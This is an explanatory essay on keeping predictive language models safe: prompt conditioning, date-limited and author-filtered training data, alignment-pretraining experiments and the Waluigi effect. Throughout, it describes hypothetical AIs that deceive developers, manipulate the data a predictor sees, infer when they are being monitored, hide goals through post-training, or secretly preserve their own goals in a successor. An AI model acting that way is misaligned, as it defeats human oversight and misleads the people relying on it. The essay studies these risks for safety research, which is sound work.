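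The floor explains why a near-term prediction is not always safer. Asking about next month instead of 2050 leaves less time for somebody to build an AI, but also less time for humans to solve a hard problem. The floor also explains why Jermyn rejects one way around the five-year limit, in which a user asks for five years of research, puts that research into a new prompt as if it existed today, and asks for five more years. Humans would almost never produce five years of research overnight, so the most likely explanation is a powerful AI.

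Each independent detail that helps rule out a parody also lowers h. james.lucassen and evhub recommend the broadest condition that would still produce the desired result.

They also compare asking a predictor about a plan with carrying out the plan. Suppose a research plan has a 10 per cent chance of success. A user could ask the predictor for the paper that the researchers would write if the plan succeeded. If q is 1 in 10,000, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that the predicted paper comes from people. This seems far better than a 10 per cent chance of success, and the simulated researchers only have to write the solution down, not put it into practice. However, the comparison assumes that the predictor is nearly perfect and that any paper from people is correct. It also depends on q being small. By the same formula, carrying out the plan is always better if q is above one half.

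### Earlier dates and smaller requests

Moving the date back lowers q, because a predictor should give very little weight to a superintelligence having produced text from a time before anybody could plausibly have built one. In the table, if h is 1 in 10,000, reducing q from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million lowers the risk from 99 per cent to 1 per cent. Developers can move the date back by training only on old text, as some have done, or by training on everything and asking about a past that went differently.

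An earlier date can lower h too, because researchers in 1990 had fewer results and tools to build on. Using an earlier date helps only if it lowers q by a larger factor than h. It might barely affect human authors' ability to write a history of the Roman Empire but greatly reduce their ability to write a complete theory of how to control superintelligent machines.

Asking for less raises h. In the worked example, raising h from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 reduces the risk from 99 per cent to 1 per cent without any change in the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues also warn against asking for more than the model can produce. If a model cannot solve the alignment problem, a prompt for a full solution still makes an AI author more likely, without improving the output.

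They suggest ordering prompts from likely to unlikely, measuring how the quality of the answers changes, and stopping when the quality no longer improves. This would keep the user close to what they call the capability elicitation frontier, the most that the model can do. The procedure requires somebody to evaluate at least one answer from beyond the useful range, so it reduces the exposure but doesn't eliminate it.

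This approach can work only for results that humans could conceivably produce. For anything else, h is effectively zero and the predictor has to attribute the result to an AI. Hubinger and colleagues put the limit at roughly what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, say, five years. Above that, they think, no better choice of prompt can make conditioning safe. In 2023 they hoped that the first models able to transform the world would still be useful below this limit, and that people could use them to help align stronger ones.

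### Whether the premises hold

Users cannot read q and h off a model, and their own estimates may differ from the predictor's values, which are the relevant ones. Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that has learned enough about international politics to assign an extremely low probability to a major nuclear war. A user who thought such a war fairly plausible would underestimate the risk of a prompt describing one. For predictions about the future, the user could first query the model for its probability of the event, but this is much harder for alternative versions of the present.

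In the worked example, james.lucassen and evhub also assume that the AI knows what users will ask for and can fake a matching world with a probability of about one. If it had only a 1 in 10 chance of matching a particular prompt, q would be ten times smaller. In a comment on their essay, Jermyn suggested choosing at random among many useful prompts, so that the AI would have to guess.

Lucassen doubted that this would help. In his example, at most one of four helpful events can happen, and each has a 1 in 8 chance of happening naturally. If the user picks one at random, the AI has a 1 in 4 chance of having prepared the right one, so the odds of manipulation double. The odds also double if the user specifies only that one of the four happened, which has a natural probability of one half. Picking at random is therefore no better than using the vaguer prompt. Because the example is very simple,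 Lucassen still wanted a proof before giving up on the idea.

A model may also detect that it has been given a prompt. This would especially undermine a description of a world without AI, because people can only prompt language models in a world that has AI. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that users can reliably disguise a prompt, because some things are much easier to check than to produce. RSA-2048, for instance, is a very large product of two primes. Anyone given the primes could multiply them to check the answer, but finding them is extremely hard. Documents from a more advanced world might contain similar details that today's users cannot forge.

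They are more hopeful about a model that recognises the prompt and still predicts what its data would show if the description were true. They consider such a model plausible, but it depends on how training generalises.

Predicting future text requires a model to generalise beyond the dates in its training data. A model trained only on existing text might treat a document dated 2050 as fiction written today. Hubinger and colleagues found hints of this in a GPT-3.5 model, which often classified newspaper articles as inauthentic when they were dated after 2022, even if it had classified the same articles as authentic with earlier dates. But the results were erratic. The model could classify an article as inauthentic when dated 2050 and authentic when dated 2100, and it classified a report of snow in New York in July as authentic. These were informal tests of a model from 2022, and the researchers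 drew only a weak conclusion. Training on text in chronological order might help, because the model would repeatedly have to predict text written later than anything it had trained on.

Counterfactual pasts raise the opposite problem, because the model has too much information. If its training data runs to 2022, it includes overwhelming evidence that there was no nuclear war in 2020. A prompt describing one might lead the model to predict an alternative history, as the user intends, but it might instead predict text from a novel, or from a world in which a superintelligence had falsified the record. Jermyn worries about a subtler failure, in which the prompt rules out the industrial revolution but the model still predicts aeroplanes later because they are so common in the training data.

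Hubinger and colleagues propose testing a model by changing the number of spatial dimensions to seven in a passage from an electromagnetism textbook. The model might derive the correct physics for seven dimensions, continue with the original passage, or write science fiction. Only the first result would suggest that it can follow a false premise to its consequences. Even then, it would be a large step from deriving seven-dimensional physics to predicting the history of a world without computers.

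Finally, a model's own existence is evidence about the past. A model that has information about its size, architecture and training data could infer that somebody manufactured powerful chips and collected a huge amount of text. If it treated this as a fixed fact, every history it predicted would lead to its own creation, even if the prompt said that AI had been banned. Training only on old documents does not remove this evidence, because the network is still modern. Limiting requests to the years between the last document and the model's completion does not help much either, because the model may lack information about how long its development took and predict that it was completed during those years.

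### Predictions that make themselves true

An otherwise harmless AI in the predicted world can still cause problems if it is another predictor. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that forecasts share prices for investors. If it predicts a fall, the investors sell and the price falls. Predicting a rise might have been self-fulfilling too, so accuracy alone does not determine which prediction the model should make. The model might favour the most stable outcome, since stable outcomes are easier to predict. This could be very bad for people, because living people are harder to predict than dead ones.

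Training on historical data does not determine whether a model will behave like this. The model's predictions never affected that data, so training neither rewarded nor penalised it for taking such effects into account. A prompt could say that nobody will read the prediction, but people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a manipulative AI might again be the best explanation.

Hubinger and colleagues consider a more natural arrangement, in which people commit in advance to ignore the output if a random number generator gives a certain result. The predictor is then prompted with that result. No AI could influence a truly random number, but the prompt can contain only a report of the number, which an AI could falsify. Other predictors might also forecast what this one would have output, and people might act on those forecasts. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should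 probably contain no powerful AI at all, not even aligned AI.

Predicting the past is more helpful here, because a prediction made today cannot cause an event that has already happened. But the model has to recognise that it is not in the past itself, and avoid treating the predictions of similar models elsewhere as bound to match its own.

### Users who ask for more

A careful prompt protects only the people who use it. Anyone with access to the same model can remove the description of an AI-free world and ask directly for the best technology of 2060. Trying a new prompt takes far fewer resources than training a new model, so showing others how to build a good predictor does not teach them to use it safely. Even someone on a careful team might leave out the description when asking about their great-grandchildren's lives or a share price in the year they plan to retire.

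Hubinger and colleagues therefore think that a developer relying on this safeguard would have to be quick as well as careful, using the model to reduce the wider danger before less careful people had equivalent models. Deliberate misuse is also a risk. Predictions about a world in which war had prevented advanced AI might be a good source of human safety research, but a user could just as easily ask for that world's weapons research. Those weapon designs would be more reliable the better the safeguard kept malign AI out of the prediction.

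### When the data might come from a simulation

None of these prompts rule out the simulation-hypothesis route, because agents who simulate the predictor's data could simulate a world without AI as easily as any other. Hubinger and colleagues observe that this creates a second minimum level of risk for even a safe prompt, set by the model's credence that it is in a simulation. Using an earlier date does not reduce this minimum, because the agents could simulate any period.

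Paul Christiano made a more general version of the argument in a 2016 blog post about the universal prior, also called the Solomonoff prior. As Mark Xu explains in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020), the prior assigns a weight to every computer program that could generate a given string of data. Shorter programs get more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. An ideal reasoner would start from this prior, discard the programs that don't match its observations, and predict with the rest.

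Christiano worries that some short programs compute universes with simple laws, where intelligent beings could evolve. These beings might work out that reasoners elsewhere use the universal prior, and write a string that such a reasoner would take as a prediction of its own data. The string would match the data exactly until an important decision depended on the next prediction, and then the beings would change it to serve their aims. The correct explanation of the data has to specify both our universe and the sensor that supplies the data. The beings can pick out the sensor themselves, so the program containing them might be shorter and therefore have more weight.

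*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a scenario in which people ask an inductive reasoner to predict what a human will write after thinking in a sealed room for a year, so that they can use the answer without waiting. A hypothesis containing manipulative beings could match every earlier observation from the sensor and differ from the correct hypothesis only in the answer it predicts.

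The blogger nostalgebraist, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, doubts that the argument works, because the beings would have to understand the reasoner well enough to control its predictions while using less computation than it does. The reasoner has to run them alongside its other hypotheses. A commenter agreed that the beings would need a more efficient algorithm, but replied that this is common, because there are usually faster and slower ways to solve the same problem. This reply makes the attack possible in principle, but does not establish that such beings would have enough weight to affect a real model.

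Cole Wyeth used to think that the supposed attack in this argument was just good reasoning. On this view, if an ideal reasoner concludes that it may be in a simulation whose operators may interfere, perhaps we should believe this too. Wyeth partly abandoned this view in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025). A commenter on the essay suggested that the problem is less about what to believe than about how to act, since a reasoner could refuse to do what its simulators want. Hubinger and colleagues consider a similar refusal to give in to blackmail, but think it would require training something more like an agent, which using a predictor is supposed to avoid.

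It is also unclear how closely a neural network resembles the universal prior. In the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*, one reader worried that strange prompts would lead to manipulative AIs for the reasons Christiano gave. The reply was that a language model's prior comes from its training data, and there is no reason for it to favour the shortest program over what usually happens in the world. This is a good reason not to apply Christiano's argument directly to today's models, but it is less reassuring about a model that has learned a general way to search for explanations, because that search might include simulations even if no training example required them.

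Hubinger and colleagues propose using the fixed physical "camera" described earlier, but it is difficult to train a predictor that has one. The simplest way to represent the camera may be to consider every possible source of the data, including simulations, because ruling simulations out takes extra information.

This could also make the optimizer route more likely. A deceptive network would not need to store an account of the camera, because it could work out which account served its aims when needed. Hubinger and colleagues suggest making the data collection as simple as possible, so that an honest account is easy to learn. They do not think prompting can solve the problem, and they expect that confidence in any solution would require inspecting the network.

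Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda propose a different approach in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their system imitates a human who is available to answer questions. It keeps every explanation of the human's behaviour that has substantial weight and assigns each possible action the lowest probability it has under any of them. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the human what to do.

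Suppose an honest explanation gives a safe action a probability of 0.9 and a harmful one 0.1, while a malign explanation gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The system takes each action with the lower of its two probabilities, 0.1, and asks the human with the remaining probability of 0.8. The malign explanation therefore cannot raise the probability of the harmful action above the honest explanation's 0.1, and each answer from the human provides evidence against it. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that an event that would be sufficiently unlikely with the human in control remains unlikely with the system in control, and that the system asks less often over time.

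The proof requires the true explanation to be among those the system keeps. Keeping more explanations makes this more likely, but they will disagree more often, so the system will have to ask more questions. It also needs someone who can answer them, such as a researcher who can say what she would write next. Nobody can provide the next page of a report from a world where the chip factories burned down.

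## Training only on old or human-written text

A prompt that describes a world without AI conflicts with other things the model has learned. If the prompt describes a nuclear war, for example, the model has also learned from evidence that the war never happened. Developers can avoid this conflict by removing the contradicting documents before training. A model trained only on text from before 1931 doesn't need a prompt saying that chips were banned, because almost nothing in its data suggests that computers exist.

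Developers can filter training data by date, keeping only text from before a chosen year; by author, keeping only text that people wrote; or by topic, removing text about misbehaving AI. All three filters affect which agents the model simulates. Date and author filters make the model less likely to predict an AI's writing at all, while a topic filter changes what sort of AI it predicts.

### Why stating a date is not enough

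Much of the evidence on stated dates comes from people testing forecasts, who ask a model to predict, as of some past date, an event whose outcome is already known. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that these tests can go wrong because events after the chosen date shaped both the outcome and the text people later wrote. A model trained on that text can pick up information about the outcome even if the question never appears in its data.

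For example, a user might tell a modern model that the date is January 2020 and ask whether to open a restaurant that spring. The model might advise against it, without mentioning a pandemic, because so much of its training text from after that date is about restaurants that closed.

*Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?* (2025) found that telling a model to ignore everything after a given date only partly works. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), such prompts are especially unreliable when the later knowledge is only causally connected to the question, as in the restaurant example. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) reports that prompts built around recall work better than prompts for direct answers or step-by-step reasoning, with the largest gains on these indirect cases. But the safeguard in the previous section depends on the model's inference about who wrote the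 text, which relies on the same kind of indirect evidence.

A date filter also lowers the probability the predictor assigns to a superintelligence already existing, and unlike a prompt, it does this without adding an improbable event that the predictor must account for.

### A model from 1930

Several groups have built models with early cutoff dates, mostly to study history and forecasting. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law published before 1931. They chose that date because American works published by the end of 1930 are out of copyright. Although talkie wasn't built for safety, it is a good test of how well a date filter works and what its drawbacks are.

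To measure how training only on old text affects performance, talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" with the same architecture and the same amount of computation on FineWeb, a collection of recent web pages. On average, talkie scored lower than its twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models performed similarly on core language understanding and numeracy.

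Levine and colleagues suspect that much of the remaining gap comes from bad transcription and from the subjects that old books cover. Nobody published digitally in 1930, so software had to transcribe every page from a scan. In controlled experiments, a model trained on the output of conventional transcription software reached 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 per cent. Newer AI transcription tools make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which training on old text is meant to exclude.

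To check the cutoff, the researchers measured talkie's loss per byte on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. The loss rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off, as one would expect if the filter had removed most later knowledge.

Filtering did not remove all the later text from talkie's training data. A library may record the wrong date for a book, or an old book may carry a modern introduction. Despite a classifier trained to reject documents with anachronistic word sequences, an earlier 7-billion-parameter version of talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The larger version also had some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

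But The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when someone asked talkie whether a second world war was coming, it answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away". A tester who asked only that question would have concluded that the filter had worked. Leaked knowledge can appear in some answers and not others, so a few answers without it are weak evidence that the training data contains no later text.

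Traces of the scanning process are more worrying for safety than a stray footnote about the United Nations, which gives a predictor no evidence that an AI wrote the page. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, note that a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google". That phrase is evidence that somebody with computers collected the text, even though the text itself may be Victorian. A sufficiently capable model might infer this from scanning errors alone, and then try to predict what else existed when the scans were made.

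Today's models seem far from such reasoning. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* quotes Duvenaud as saying that, as far as the team can tell, talkie cannot work out its own cutoff date. He also said that talkie does not know what a language model is, according to Highload's Ukrainian-language article *Вінтажний чат-бот*. This is reassuring about talkie, but the safeguard is meant for much stronger predictors.

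### What an early cutoff costs

Luo and colleagues trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, web addresses and publishers' details from the text, and built a new tokenizer so it would not introduce modern vocabulary. They compared the base model with several others on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

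| Model | Dates of training text | Parameters (billions) | Correct on ARC-Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeCapsuleLLM-v2 | 1800–1875 | 1.22 | 30.3% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1837–1899 | 0.34 | 33.9% |
| GPT-1900 | up to 1900 | 3.29 | 36.7% |
| TypewriterLM | 1700–1913 | 7.24 | 43.3% |
| talkie | up to 1930 | 13 | 55.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | up to 2019 | 1.55 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | up to 2025 | 4 | 77.4% |

These models differ in more than the date of their training text, and some school science is newer than 1930. Still, talkie only slightly outperforms GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with about an eighth as many parameters.

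Hubinger and colleagues warned in 2023 that training only on the past could make a predictor much less competitive, because it rules out many useful prompts and much of the available text. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens from before 1931, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They planned to release a GPT-3-level successor to the 13-billion-parameter talkie in the summer of 2026, but in September *Time Machine Experiments* still described talkie as one of the largest models of its type. Even a model as capable as the original ChatGPT would be of little use for difficult safety research.

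A later cutoff would exclude less useful text. The safeguard only requires that the text come from a time when a powerful AI was very unlikely to have written it. A cutoff of 2015, for example, would keep almost all of twentieth-century science and exclude nearly all fluent machine-written prose. Researchers in finance already build models with recent cutoffs, so that they can test a model on old market data without its training text revealing what happened next. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several such projects. One of them, ChronoGPT, has a separate version for each year from 1999 to 2024. These models are small too. According to Luo and colleagues, the largest of the yearly families reaches 4 billion parameters.

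Hubinger and colleagues also suggest collecting a very large and varied dataset now, so that developers could still train useful predictors on it long after newer text has become unsafe. The dataset would become less useful as the world changed, though more slowly than an archive from 1930 would.

A later cutoff also lets in more writing about AI, but even early corpora can contain stories about dangerous artificial beings. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which manufactured workers destroy humanity, dates from 1920, and *Frankenstein* is a century older. An early cutoff therefore makes the model less likely to simulate a malign artificial author, but does not rule it out.

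Nobody seems to have published a test of whether date-limited models are less likely to act like villainous AIs. Comparing talkie with its twin would be an obvious first test. A model trained only on text up to 1930 would have little basis for interpreting the phrase "You are an AI assistant", so a tester might have to describe a mechanical clerk instead. A good result also wouldn't show whether the model is less likely to imitate human villains, who are common in old books.

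### Chat training lets modern AI back in

The base version of talkie only continues text. To make it answer questions, Levine and colleagues first trained it on questions and answers drawn from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar books. Then they had it respond to synthetic prompts, used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the responses, and trained it towards the preferred ones. The judge's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of five. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6.

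The researchers acknowledge that feedback from a modern AI inevitably makes talkie's behaviour anachronistic. After this stage, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote listicles. Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *Introducing talkie*, concludes that the base model, unlike the chat model, is free of modern material.

A preference for numbered lists is harmless, but it shows that an AI judge can pass on habits nobody asked for. The base model might predict a letter-writer of 1925, while the chat model predicts whatever kind of speaker Claude rated highly. This partly undoes the date filter, because the answers depend on the preferences of an AI that the filter was meant to exclude. Levine and colleagues hope eventually to use their own models trained on old text as judges.

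Luo and colleagues did more to keep modern language out of the answers. Every answer in TypewriterLM's chat training could contain only words from a passage written before 1913 and a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". A program rejected any answer that broke this rule. Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, which people then reviewed. The researchers used these examples to train TypewriterLM to write questions itself, and produced 287,860 more question-answer pairs. A modern model still chose which pairs to keep, so its choices could affect the result, but it could not add text to the answers.

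Developers of models with recent cutoffs have a similar problem. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) requires the chat data to respect the same cutoff as the pre-training data. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) instead uses OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to check each modern example and discard any that might be time-specific. This filter works well enough against news, since most instructions are about formats, mathematics or code. It was not designed to remove AI-written text, and it would keep an AI-written answer about fractions because the content isn't tied to a date.

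### Removing what AIs wrote

An author filter would remove text written by AIs but keep recent human text, avoiding many of the drawbacks of an early cutoff. The training data would still contain many references to AIs. Hubinger and colleagues describe the filter as a way of shaping the predictor's "camera", the process that turns the world into its data. The hope is that the model would learn that its camera never records AI output, and would go on predicting human authors even for text from a future full of AIs.

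One of their three objections is that if any AI-written text gets through, the rule "never predict an AI" no longer fits the training data, so the model is unlikely to learn it. Removing all such text would be hard. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 per cent of web pages are AI-written, and a detector removes 95 per cent of those without removing any human-written ones. AI-written pages would still make up about 2 per cent of what remains, or roughly 10 billion tokens in a corpus of 500 billion.

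That would help greatly with ordinary prompts, but less with ambitious ones. In the opening example of an excellent technical report, an AI was a thousand times more likely than a human to write something so good. If AI wrote 2 per cent of the documents, such a report would still be about twenty times more likely to come from an AI than from a human. Reducing the probability of an AI author to 1 per cent would require the detector to miss no more than about one in 40,000 AI-written pages.

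Another objection is that developers do not control what the model learns about how its data was collected. A dataset with no AI-written text fits the rule that data collection always excludes such text, but it also fits the rule that data collection excludes it only before 2026. The two rules give the same predictions throughout training and differ only when someone asks the model to predict future text. Nobody yet understands well how models learn such details of their data collection.

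Hubinger and colleagues consider one objection perhaps fatal. A malign AI could persuade, pay or deceive people into publishing what it wanted, and their text would pass even a perfect author filter. Milder versions of this problem don't require malice. In the hypothetical loop described earlier, a chatbot influences the papers even though people write every word.

This objection is strongest when the predictor already assigns a fairly high probability to a malign superintelligence. An early cutoff date lowers that probability, but an author filter doesn't, because human-written news may well discuss powerful AI systems. The filter probably still gives some protection against a weaker AI, which may leave fewer or less exact traces if it has to work through human writers. The most reliable evidence that a person wrote a text is often its age, so a strict author filter may discard much of the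 recent text it was meant to keep.

### Removing or adding stories about AI

A chatbot's prompt usually has the model predict what an AI would write, so filtering AI-written text out of the training data doesn't help much. The chatbot's behavior still depends on how the model predicts an AI would behave. If most of the AIs in the training data lie and seize power, the model might predict that the assistant will do the same. This idea is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

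Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each one on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a "midtraining" stage. For one model, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI and unflattering text about other intelligent non-humans. They replaced the 9.3 per cent of web documents that the blocklist flagged with repeats of unflagged ones.

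Two further models were trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. In one set of documents the AI chose a misaligned action, and in the other it chose an aligned one. The documents included news articles, research papers and science fiction.

The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions, each with two possible actions. For example, the assistant could design a successor that shares its developers' goals or one that secretly preserves the assistant's own goals. The researchers had written synthetic documents for the questions based on articles, but not for those based on textbooks. The table shows the share of misaligned choices.

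| Training data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned-AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned-AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

Because the researchers presented the answers in both orders, random guessing would give 50 per cent. The unfiltered model was not far from that, and the one trained on extra stories about misaligned AIs did no worse than chance. The extra stories also had no effect on the textbook questions. The evidence that bad examples do harm comes mainly from the filtered model, but the blocklist also removed a lot of neutral discussion, so the improvement may not be due only to removing the bad examples.

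The evidence that good examples help is much stronger. Adding them also worked better than filtering, perhaps because many of the added documents describe an AI that considers the harmful action and explains why it refuses. The filtered training data contained hardly any descriptions of an AI facing such a choice.

These differences partly survived post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, against 9 per cent for the model trained with aligned documents. Oddly, the model trained on extra stories of misaligned AIs now did better than the unfiltered one. Adding aligned documents reduced average scores on seven capability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points, while filtering reduced them by about 1. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, that they lacked the resources to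 repeat the training runs, and that choosing between two written answers is very different from acting over many steps.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a larger test with the same synthetic documents. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about aligned AIs and another on the same number about misaligned ones. A third copy was trained on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training.

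On the earlier study's questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most tests of ordinary chat, the copy trained on misaligned AIs did about as well as the one trained on aligned AIs, and both matched or beat the third copy. On tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass only by cheating, the copies' averages did not differ significantly.

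OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment in either form may make the subject more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour faster in later training. This explanation would also fit the odd result in Tice and colleagues' post-trained models, and it counts against the simple view that a model copies whichever AIs it has read about. But OpenAI's experiment did not filter anything out, so it doesn't show whether a model that had never read about misaligned AIs would behave better.

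The content of the added documents may matter more than their number. Researchers at Anthropic used 41 million tokens of documents about a model's spec, a written account of how it should behave, compared with about 340 million tokens in each of OpenAI's runs. They then fine-tuned the model on aligned behaviour. The combination reduced misalignment in agent tests more than fine-tuning alone, with either 1,250 or 80,000 fine-tuning examples. OpenAI had deliberately left out this fine-tuning, so the two results are compatible. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) starts much earlier, adding text about a chosen persona from the first token of pre-training.

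Adding stories to make the AIs a model predicts better behaved also conflicts with the author filter. Tice and colleagues used AI models to write all of their nearly 15 million synthetic documents. Training on these documents teaches the model that some of its data comes from AIs. That may be justified for a chatbot, which has to predict an AI anyway, but it would undermine the main safeguard for a predictor that is supposed to attribute everything to people.

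### Search can develop in any text

A network trained only on old or human-written text can still learn to search, because the age and authorship of a text don't determine what computation the network uses to predict it. For example, newspapers of the 1920s printed chess games and old journals are full of proofs, and learning to search can help a network predict both.

Filtering might still make it harder for a learned optimizer that had already acquired its own aim to deceive its developers, because it would not have read about how they train and monitor models. Tice and colleagues give a related reason for removing some technical text: detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning could help the model infer when somebody is watching. The benefit would last only until a prompt or later training supplied the missing information.

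They also suggest that a model which starts post-training already predicting that AIs will behave well may be less likely to acquire a bad goal during post-training and then hide it. This would help against the fine-tuning route, but they have not tested it. Their questions could not settle the matter, because the questions measure which action the model predicts for an AI assistant, and a network with a hidden goal could choose the aligned answer every time.

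## Whether a prompted character stays in place: the Waluigi effect and persona collapse

Most of the safeguards so far try to keep dangerous characters out of a prediction. A user could instead accept that the model will predict some character, and use the prompt to describe a good one. The prompt might introduce Alice, a clever, honest and harmless assistant, and then ask her the user's question. This usually gets better answers than the question alone, because a character described as clever and honest is more likely to answer correctly.

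This safeguard works only if the model keeps predicting Alice as described. Cleo Nardo (2023), in *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that such a prompt also makes her opposite easier to bring out, and that in long conversations the model ends up playing that opposite. Later experiments have found that characters do change, both with the text of a conversation and with further training, but they give much less support to the idea that characters reverse suddenly and permanently.

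### Why describing a good character might invite a bad one

The Waluigi effect is named after the villainous counterpart of Luigi, a hero of the Super Mario video games. Nardo defines it as the effect where training a language model to have a desirable property makes it easier to get the exact opposite from it. The definition mentions training, but the main example uses only a prompt. In the prompt, another speaker tells a character named Bob that Bob hates croissants, and Bob agrees, adding that a patriot eats a full English breakfast. When the user then asks Bob a question, Nardo expects the model's prediction to mix two versions of Bob, one who hates croissants and one who secretly loves them.

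The essay makes two claims. The elicitation claim is that describing a good character makes it easier for whoever writes the next line to bring out the opposite character. The drift claim is that a long enough conversation will reach the opposite character by itself and stay there. The elicitation claim could be true of a model that never drifts.

One of Nardo's three reasons for the elicitation claim is that rules tend to appear where people break them. Anyone who finds a forum rule against discussing pink elephants will expect people there to discuss them. Similarly, a reader who opened a novel at Bob's dialogue might guess that Bob lives under a tyranny that controls breakfast and will have joined the rebels by the end.

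Another reason is that a character's opposite takes little extra information to specify. Politeness and honesty are complicated concepts, but it takes little information to say whether a character has each of them. In a hypothetical case, the concepts behind ten traits might take 1,000 bits to describe, plus one bit per trait to say whether the character has it. Once a prompt has specified the good character, ten more bits are enough to specify its opposite.

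Nardo also points out that stories tend to give their heroes an antagonist with the opposite traits. The couple in *101 Dalmatians* love dogs and simple pleasures, so a reader can partly predict what Cruella de Vil will be like.

The antagonist argument is the weakest of these for an assistant, because a villain like Cruella may become more likely to appear in the text without any change in Alice, the heroine. The argument from rules depends on wording. A prompt insisting that Alice would never, ever lie should arouse more suspicion than one that simply shows her giving correct answers. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* (2023) objects to the information argument on the grounds that many properties have no single opposite. For example, a chatbot that answers "plant :3" to every question has no obvious opposite.

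The evidence for the training version of the claim was thin in 2023. One commenter on Nardo's essay thought it came largely from Bing's chatbot, which might have been poorly fine-tuned, and proposed blind tests of base and fine-tuned models with predictions registered in advance. Nardo also argued that reinforcement learning from human feedback cannot remove a deceptive opposite, since that character gives the approved answers while people are rating them. Another commenter replied that training strengthens a character only if it affects the output during training. If the two characters give identical answers throughout, training does not favour the deceptive one. Nardo's argument therefore explains how a deceptive character might survive post-training, but not why it would become more likely.

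The experiments by Tice and colleagues are weak evidence against Nardo's elicitation claim. Their models chose misaligned actions much less often after training on stories about well-behaved AIs, but the experiments measured what the models did by default, and Nardo's claim is about what someone could get them to do.

### Whether a conversation must end with the opposite

The drift claim relies on an asymmetry. A Bob who secretly loves croissants can condemn them to hide it, so no amount of condemnation completely rules him out, but one word of praise rules out a Bob who really hates croissants, because he would never praise them. Nardo conjectured that the bad characters are "attractor states", which a conversation eventually falls into and doesn't leave, and cited conversations in which Bing's chatbot turned rude and never became polite again.

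A commenter replied with a toy model. The good character always says A. The bad character says A half the time and B half the time, and each character starts with a probability of one half. Every A doubles the odds in favour of the good character, so after n A's in a row, Bayes' rule gives

P(bad | n A's) = 1 / (1 + 2ⁿ)

| A's in a row | Probability of the bad character | Chance that the next reply is B | Chance that a new conversation contains a B by this point |
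|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 25% |
| 5 | 1/33 | 1/66 | 48.4% |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | 1/2,050 | 49.95% |

After five A's, the bad character has a probability of 1/33. With no limit on the conversation's length, the chance that a B ever appears is one half. Predicting from the mixture one reply at a time gives every conversation the same probability as tossing a coin at the start and keeping the character it picks. Half the time the coin picks the good character, who never says B.

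Nardo is right about the asymmetry, since a single B proves that the character is bad but no run of As fully proves that it is good. Good behaviour is still evidence of a good character whenever a bad one would sometimes have behaved badly. In the toy model, this evidence accumulates fast enough to make a later B very unlikely.

Collapse is inevitable only if the chance of a bad reply, given that all earlier replies were good, stays high enough that its sum over successive replies grows without limit. In the toy model the sum reaches only about 0.63. *Research Report Incorrectness Cascades Corrected* describes another model of Nardo's that meets this condition. Its predictor uses only the last token, so earlier good behaviour doesn't lower the risk. After a typical token, it produces an unusual one 1 per cent of the time, and after an unusual token it always produces another. The chance that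 every token is still typical is 37 per cent after 100 tokens and less than 1 per cent after 500.

Real language models also lose access to earlier text, because they can process only a limited amount at once, called the context window. In the discussion below Nardo's essay, one commenter considered a version of the toy model in which the window holds ten replies and the bad character keeps saying B once it has said it. The probability of the bad character never falls below 1/1,025, so a B must eventually appear, and the model never recovers.

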